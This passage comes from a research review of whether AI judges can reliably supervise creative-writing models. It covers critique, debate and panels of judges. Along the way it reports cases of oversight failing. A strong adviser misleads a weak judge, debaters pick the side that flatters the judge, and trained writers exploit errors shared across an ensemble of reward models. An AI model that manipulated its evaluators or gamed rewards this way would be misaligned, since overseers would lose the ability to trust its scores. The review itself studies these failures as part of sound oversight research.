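Both views imply that a judge much stronger than the writer should be able to supervise it, and human evaluators have confirmed this in two studies. In the first, by Rajendhran and colleagues, readers preferred the writer trained on Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts to its original version.

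The improvement carried over to much longer stories than the judge had assessed in training, where prompts asked for up to 4,000 words. On prompts that asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, GPT-5.4 gave the trained writer an average score of 44.1, compared with −11.8 for the original writer and 71.4 for stories by people. The trained writer's stories were usually too short, averaging 72% of the requested length.

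By the end of training, Gemini 3 Flash already ranked the trained writer's stories above its own, and scores on held-out prompts were still rising. If the quality of a judge's own writing set a firm limit, progress should have slowed by then. But over-optimisation can also raise scores, and the human readers did not compare the writer's stories with the judge's.

In the second study, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. The judge, which they describe as a powerful language model, followed written principles and marked each greeting simply as good or bad. Trained human evaluators rated the results:

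| Writer | Rated excellent, common greetings | Rated excellent, ordinary greetings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Trained to imitate good examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts | 95.0% | 92.4% |

"Excellent" is a generous label, because a greeting needed only a weighted average of 2 out of 3 on five criteria to earn it. The results therefore show that poor greetings became rare, but not how good the best ones were. Imitating good examples achieved most of the improvement without a judge.

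Wei and colleagues tested the judge on 2,000 greetings, half of which users had often clicked on and copied. It accepted 98% of these popular greetings but also, as their published figures imply, about 27% of the unpopular ones. The writer doesn't seem to have exploited these mistakes. The judge approved 96.6% of the trained writer's common greetings, close to the human evaluators' 95.0%. But greetings are short and conventional, so a writer may have fewer ways to mislead a judge with them than with a story.

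The two studies show that a strong judge can improve a small writer in ways that people notice. Because neither repeated its training with a weaker judge, they don't show how much stronger than the writer the judge had to be.

### When writers improve after the judge's training

If the limit depends on a judge's accuracy on current texts, a judge that works well today could fail on next year's writers. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026). They trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one whichever order they came in.

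The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues tried three judge models with three training methods each. In all nine cases, the judge was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'.

Training the same judge models on the stronger models' answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The average gain of 4.1 points slightly exceeded the average loss of 3.6, so the updated judges assessed the stronger models about as well as the original judges had assessed the weaker ones. Some of the stronger models were much larger than the judges, with up to 70 billion parameters. On this evidence, the judges lost accuracy mainly because the answers were unfamiliar, and the judges' smaller size didn't prevent them from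 regaining it.

Updating a judge doesn't have to make it much worse at judging older models. Compared with the original judges, the updated ones ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate on the weaker models' answers. Training a judge on old answers and then on new ones gave a better balance than training it on either alone. Judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, so a developer would need to update the prompts as well as the texts.

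Ye and Benton also found that regular updates worked in fiction, but they needed Opus to assess the new stories. In mathematics, an answer key can supply the new labels, however strong the writer becomes.

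## Whether critique before the verdict improves a weak judge

Retraining a judge takes new labels from an expert or an answer key. Critique-then-judge avoids this by leaving the judge as it is and putting a written analysis of the stories before each verdict. The judge or a stronger model can write the critique, or two strong models can argue for different stories while the judge decides between them.

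A judge that writes its own critique has more time to work and may notice a contradiction between two scenes that it would otherwise have missed, but it gets no new information. A stronger model can point out things the judge would never have noticed, but it can also mislead the judge. Debate rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes, which helps only if the judge can tell which one is right.

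A short calculation shows what matters when the critique comes from another model. Suppose a critic recommends one of two stories and is right with probability c. The judge accepts a right recommendation with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Then

judge's accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

If the critic is right about 80% of story pairs and the judge accepts 90% of its recommendations, right or wrong, the judge is right 74% of the time. That would be a large improvement for a judge with 60% accuracy on its own. If the judge still accepts 90% of the right recommendations but only half of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 82%, which is better than the critic's. But if the critic argues for whichever story it is assigned, and so is right half the time, a judge that accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has an accuracy of 50%, however good the arguments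 are.

### When the judge writes its own critique

*LitBench* has the cleanest comparison for fiction. Its trained judges' accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when they gave reasons before naming the better story, though larger reasoning judges reached 74%. The reasons in the training data came from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, but each judge wrote its own critiques of the test stories.

The researchers briefly suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics and code but adds "textual noise" when a model judges a narrative. Another possibility is that the judges that imitated GPT-4.1's reasoning also picked up its preferences. GPT-4.1 was right on only 70% of the test pairs, close to the accuracy of those judges. The judges that answered immediately learned from the votes alone.

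*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its judge sees two continuations of a story, along with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. It analyses both on criteria such as coherence and originality, then picks one.

To train the judge, the researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had already judged. They kept only the analyses in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first, which left about 1,400. They trained the judge to imitate these analyses, then trained it on other pairs using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning.

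These are the results on 500 new pairs, with screenwriters' choices as the reference standard:

| Judge size | Score only | Copied reasoning | Copied reasoning, then practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14B | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32B | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini scored 60.0% on the same pairs. As in *LitBench*, judges that learned to copy a model's reasoning were about as accurate as that model. After practice, all three judges were more accurate than Gemini.

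Li and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 72-billion-parameter writer, and people compared the results on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer in 72.4% of comparisons with its earlier version, and the earlier version in 17.5%. They also preferred it 62.7% of the time to a writer trained the same way with a judge that gave only scores. So a smaller judge can improve a larger writer enough for people to notice. But this judge had learned from screenwriters and stronger models, so the result isn't evidence that a weak judge could do the same without that help.

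WritingPreferenceBench, the test set introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, seems at first to favour reasoning even more strongly. It has 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, matched for length and free of obvious errors, so the texts in each pair differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. In the headline comparison, reward models that reason reach 81.8% accuracy, while those that only output a score reach 52.7%.

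But the 81.8% is the best result of three reasoning models, on English only, while the 52.7% is an average of four score-only models across English and Chinese. The three reasoning models averaged 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. One of them is the same size as the best but scored 56.8% in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the best model's lead. The score-only group is also a weak comparison because it includes a reward model built for mathematics. That model's published English scores match another model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best score-only model reached 62.6% in English, level with the second-best reasoning model.

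General-purpose models trained to reason at length had no advantage on this benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which lacks that training, scored 68.7%. Every model was instructed to justify its choice, so these scores compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with none.

### Why the results conflict

The amount of relevant data probably explains part of the conflict. LitBench took its training pairs and its test from the same forum, and it had enough training pairs for a judge to learn the voters' taste directly. Li and colleagues had about a tenth as many human verdicts. Their appendix describes the preference data for both kinds of judge as machine annotations, so it isn't clear how much their score-only judges learned from screenwriters. The reward models in *Beyond Correctness* were not trained on its pairs. Reasoning may help most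 when a judge has seen few examples of the taste it must predict and has to rely on general knowledge.

How judges are trained also matters. LitBench's reasoning judges learned only by imitation, whereas practice added 5 to 6 points at every model size in *Rewarding Creativity*. Raychev and colleagues, whose preference data came from LitBench, also found that reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that gave an immediate verdict, which suggests that Reddit stories aren't inherently unsuited to reasoning. However, writers trained with the reasoning judges usually turned out worse.

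Practice doesn't always work. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if texts met Netflix's guidelines for sensitivity and quality. Rewarding correct verdicts made a reasoning judge based on Qwen2.5-7B worse on three of four tasks. After about 70 training steps, its reasoning became much shorter because guessing earned at least as much reward as reasoning. When the researchers added a bonus for longer reasoning, but only if the verdict was correct, the judge improved on both tasks they tried.

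The third difference is what counted as correct. Reddit votes reflected whatever entertained the forum. Li and colleagues' screenwriters also considered whether a continuation followed its outline and kept its characters consistent, which a judge can check point by point. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped judges when a task required explicit verification, and sometimes hurt when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Similarly, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that score-only judges did better overall on long texts, while judges that generate text did better on the reasoning tasks. In *RMGAP* (2026), a text-generating judge scored 65.7% on reasoning tasks and 62.4% on writing, while a leading score-only model scored 65.9% on reasoning and 67.7% on writing.

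None of these studies separates the three explanations. The most useful missing comparison would be to train a judge to answer immediately, using the same pairs and the same rewards for correct verdicts as Li and colleagues.

#### Do weaker judges gain more?

There is some evidence that weaker judges benefit more than stronger ones from reasoning before the verdict. In the Netflix experiment, explicit reasoning slightly lowered a leading general-purpose model's agreement with human annotators on three of four tasks, but it raised agreement on all four for Mistral-7B, a small and older model. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges on tasks involving images, found clear gains from reasoning for models with 8 billion parameters and little for models with about 30 billion. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found gains for even smaller models, though on a general benchmark where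 many answers are plainly right or wrong. But in *LitBench*, small judges lost the most from reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for fiction.

The person a judge imitates when it reasons may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Dong and colleagues had a leading model reason as each of 1,500 fictional people. On one sensitivity task, its score against human labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, depending only on the person it imitated. Asking a fiction judge for a critique without specifying a reader leaves the choice of reader to the model.

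### When a stronger model writes the critique

Saunders and colleagues found that people notice more flaws when they read a model's critiques, and a weak model judge might benefit in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in some conditions a second copy of the model criticised the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

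The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Accepting bad work is the error that matters most in training, because it teaches the writer to produce more of it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

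Where the critic did help, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly and saved the cost of the judge. Keeping the weak judge makes sense if it has something the critic lacks. In fiction, a small judge could be trained on readers' choices, and a stronger model could point out what it would miss. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could expose inconsistencies between distant parts of a piece of writing, but they didn't test this.

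A single adviser arguing to win is more dangerous. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let a strong model choose an answer and defend it while a weaker judge asked questions. The judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. In the notation above, a equalled b, so the judge added no ability to catch the adviser's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors with human judges arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

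### When two strong models argue

Debate is meant to solve this problem by giving the adviser an opponent. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can attack its weakest step. The first must then defend that step, and the argument continues until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. This lets a weak judge settle a dispute that is too complicated for it to analyse alone. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute, so that the dispute ends in something the judge can check.

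*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success, and it used fiction. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text. For comparison, other judges answered alone or questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

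| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. The formula predicts this drop in accuracy, since a judge that always agrees with an adviser who is wrong half the time will be right half the time.

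The experiment tested reading comprehension, not literary judgement. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Debate helped partly by giving the judge information from a text it couldn't see, and a model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. A judge comparing two stories can already read both, so debate wouldn't help it in this way.

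Across nine tasks in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate always beat a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. But it clearly beat the judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where nothing was hidden, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage.

The findings are much the same with newer models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of factual questions about science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

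#### Debates about matters of opinion

An earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to questions of taste. It used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku judging stronger models. Because the questions had no right answers, the group could not measure the judge's accuracy, but they could see what swayed it. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

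Before some debates, the researchers gave a model a description of the judge's supposed opinions and let it choose a side. Models tended to choose the side that would please the judge, even if they had previously supported the other. They were more persuasive when they defended their own views, but a separate model judge rated their arguments against those views as better made. So neither winning nor arguing well reliably showed what a debater believed. In a dispute over two stories, a debater that knew the judge liked emotions stated outright could praise whichever story had more of them.

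None of these experiments asked debaters to argue over which of two stories was better. How well debate would work for comparing stories depends on what the debaters disagree about.

Suppose one debater says that the story of the man clearing out his dead father's house contradicts itself. It quotes an early line, "They buried him with his watch on," and a later one in which the son winds "the watch his father had worn to the grave". The other debater replies that the son had the grave opened. The first asks for the line that says so, and there isn't one. Even a weak judge can check the quotations and search the story to confirm that nothing explains the watch, but it must still decide how much the contradiction matters.

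Now suppose the debaters disagree about whether the ending with the two cups should include the sentence about grief. The first debater says that the sentence spoils the scene by explaining it, and the second says that it gives the reader a release that the gesture alone does not. Both quote the sentence accurately, and they may even agree that the cups already imply the grief and that the sentence states it outright. But they still disagree about whether stating it makes the story better, and the judge can't settle that by checking the text. It has to rely on its own taste, which is the weakness that the debate was supposed to overcome. The debaters could instead argue about whether most experienced readers would cut the sentence, but the judge could check that claim only by asking such readers.

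## Whether a panel of judges outperforms its members

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can use several and average their scores or count their votes. One judge may overrate ornate prose and another may overrate jokes, so their errors should partly cancel. They cancel less when the error correlation is high, meaning that the judges tend to be wrong about the same texts.

### What averaging removes

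Let a judge's error be its score for a story minus the reference standard's score. Suppose that n judges have equally large errors, and that r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Then

variance of the panel's error = [r + (1 − r) / n] × variance of one judge's error

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With seven judges, the number that Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark once used, and r = 0.6, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4/7, or about 0.66. If the seven judges were independent, it would be 0.14. The panel is therefore equivalent to about one and a half independent judges (1 / 0.66), and adding more judges would never raise that above 1.7.

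| Error correlation | 3 judges are worth | 7 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

What remains is whatever the judges get wrong together. If all seven prefer the draft that explains the two cups, so will their average.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a developer can't detect this shared error by comparing the judges' scores. If every judge gives ornate stories 10 points too many, the scores are the same as if those stories really were 10 points better. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share, so the developer needs verdicts from outside the panel, such as those of expert readers.

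### Asking one judge several times

The simplest panel is one judge that reads each story several times. Averaging six of Opus's readings would cut the noise in its scores from 4 or 5 points to about 2, but all six would reflect the same taste. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge matched people's average ratings about as well as two randomly chosen people did. Averaging several model judgments improved the match only modestly, while adding more people improved it substantially.

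A developer can also give one judge several prompts, as Ye and Benton did when they used their three best rubrics together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this more directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, though on general chatbot responses. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and two judges with different styles of prompt shared as many errors as two with the same style. Training a second copy of the same judge from a different random seed added only about a tenth of an independent judge.

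Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine large models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Rewording the prompt, reordering the possible answers or adding randomness to the models' output barely changed that number. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it slightly, because the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. A critique before the verdict could therefore help an individual judge and still make a panel less useful.

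### Panels of different models

Using different models should help more, and early results were encouraging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which together cost less than a seventh as much. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with people was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

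Most of that advantage didn't come from pooling. Haiku alone reached 0.75, and it slightly beat the panel on another set of questions. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.73. Pooling helped more when the judges ranked chatbots. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with public votes, compared with 0.88 for its best members.

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, used a task closer to fiction, where taste matters and people often disagree. Twenty models gave advice on 100 personal conflicts and then judged one another's advice. How well a model gave advice was only weakly related to how consistently it judged. The council's ranking of nine models correlated at about 0.92 with a ranking by 102 people, though one member, DBRX Instruct, did about as well alone. Adding judges beyond about nine brought little benefit.

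The council's advantage over its members at telling models apart depends partly on how its votes are counted. When all 20 votes on a comparison counted as separate evidence, the council separated 90.5% of pairs of models by more than the margin of error, while the average judge separated 53%. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the votes to one majority verdict, the council separated 73.7% of pairs, exactly as many as Mistral Large did alone. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately can create false confidence. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses and tested whether their ten judges clearly favoured the better ones. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when every vote counted as independent, but in 52% when each pair counted once.

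#### Panels that judge stories

The closest test on fiction is less encouraging. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated them for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The three judges agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones.

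Readers without expertise rated the stories much as the three model judges did, but two graduate students with creative-writing experience rated them differently. The students' ratings generally matched automated measures of novelty, surprise and diversity, on which the human stories did better. The model judges and the untrained readers seem to have responded mostly to linguistic complexity, including the number of words. Averaging the three judges' scores could not correct this, and a developer without the expert ratings might have taken the judges' close agreement as proof of accuracy.

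Agreement among judges is still some evidence that they are right. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and o3 rated creative analogies and combinations of concepts. A human rater's agreement with the panel rose to 75% when all three judges agreed, although this rater was one of the study's authors. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% when not, but nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

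### Better models make more similar mistakes

One might hope that new models would make better panels. They are more accurate, but they also tend to make the same mistakes.

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

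Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion using a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If this holds for fiction, a panel of leading models could share a bias toward stories like their own.

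The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain and colleagues compared small open models with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and then with a larger group that included three Gemini models:

| Panel | Worth in independent judges (general) | Average judge, general | Majority vote, general | Average judge, safety | Majority vote, safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
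| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| GPT, Claude, Grok and three Geminis | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

Voting raised the five small judges' accuracy on general responses by 4.5 percentage points. If their errors had been independent, five judges with 66% accuracy would have reached about 78%. One leading model reached 92% alone, well above both the panel's actual accuracy and that estimate, so a panel of weak judges was no substitute for a strong one on this task.

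Adding more independent judges doesn't help a panel much if they are too inaccurate. Adding the small models to the leading ones roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, but on general responses the three best models were more accurate together than all eleven. On safety, where the leading models had only a small advantage, the mixed panel did best. Fiction may be more like the safety test, because large general-purpose models don't reliably outperform small ones at judging it. If so, a small judge trained on readers' choices could add something that another leading model would not, but this is a guess until someone measures error correlations on stories.

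Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel can sometimes be made more diverse without losing accuracy. Their 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes on questions about what sentences imply. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges, which had largely duplicated one another, with models ranked 15th or lower made the panels slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

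#### The best member often wins

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Kohli's panel of nine judges matched its best member on one dataset and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points lower on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right.

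This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer can't identify the best judge without expert verdicts on stories. A panel at least avoids relying on the worst judge alone. But Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, show that a single judge with a strong bias can distort a panel's mean however many judges there are, and they recommend averages that resist outliers. The median, a familiar example, protects against one bad judge but not against a mistake that most judges share.

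### Panels under training pressure

A writer trained on a panel's scores can exploit any error that remains after averaging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued that ensembles (panels of reward models) are an effective defence against over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion.

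In one study, researchers trained five language models from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two reward models built on different language models picked different ones more than half the time. They disagreed even more after a writing model was trained to score well with one of them.

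That disagreement makes an ensemble useful, because when one member overrates a text, the others may not. Ensembles of five reward models produced better results than single ones, and they worked best when their members came from different language models. Writers still exploited weaknesses that every member shared. Summaries became too short when the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality, and a chatbot overused formulaic answers.

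Larger ensembles can't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training against it leads to the writer that the bias favours. Afrin and Shihab show how searching harder uses up a panel's advantage. Suppose that a developer generates K stories and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the panel's error, and the errors have no unusually heavy tails, that score overstates the story's quality on average by at most

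√(2 × v × ln K)

apart from any constant generosity towards every story. Suppose that one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 16 stories, the limit is 23.5 points for one judge and 19.1 for the panel of seven with r = 0.6. If the developer chooses from 64 stories instead, the panel's limit rises to 23.4. Generating four times as many stories therefore cancels almost the whole benefit of six extra judges. These are upper limits, so the actual overstatement may be smaller.

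### Averaging tastes

So far, a difference between a judge and the reference standard has counted as an error. But if two judges differ because they represent readers with different tastes, averaging their scores may remove differences the developer wants to keep. A panel might favour stories that nobody dislikes over stories that some readers would love.

Whether it does depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose that five judges each give a safe story 7 out of 10, while two give a stranger story 10 and the other three give it 6:

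| How the panel decides | Safe story | Stranger story | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mean | 7 | 7.6 | Stranger |
| Median | 7 | 6 | Safe |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 7 | 5.6 | Safe |
| Lowest score | 7 | 6 | Safe |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | Safe |

Strong enthusiasm raises the plain mean, so averaging doesn't always favour the inoffensive story. The methods that do favour it are mostly ones developers use to guard against bad judges. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, because disagreement can be a sign that a text has fooled some of the judges, though judges can also disagree because a text is unusual.

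Averaging the judges' scores has a different weakness in training. If half the judges like dark endings and half dislike them equally, their preferences cancel and the writer doesn't learn whether to write dark endings. It learns only about qualities that the panel favors or disfavors overall, such as coherence. Model judges may also share a fondness for ornate prose, so the resulting writing won't necessarily be bland or inoffensive to human readers.

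Human panels can have conflicting standards too. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that a crowd's average rating of summaries can be reliable and still differ from the experts' standard. Three experts predicted the average rating of five crowd workers no better than a model judge did. Averaging all eight people's ratings would have produced a standard that neither group held.

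Averaging experts' opinions should lose less, since they tend to agree closely on creative writing. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recounts a 1975 experiment in which someone retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won a National Book Award, and submitted it under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin rejected it, although it wrote that several people there had read the novel "with admiration for writing and style". One rejection proves little, but it shows that publishers may reject an unusual book even when several of their readers admire it.

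Current panels of models are poor at predicting how divided readers would be, so they would not much help a developer who wanted to keep some divisive stories. The 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested reproduced the spread of human opinion only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

Another option is to reward each story by its highest score. This would protect a story that only one judge rates highly, but the writer could then succeed by fooling whichever judge is easiest to fool. Using the lowest score makes exploitation harder because the writer has to satisfy every judge, but a single judge can then deny an unusual story a high reward.
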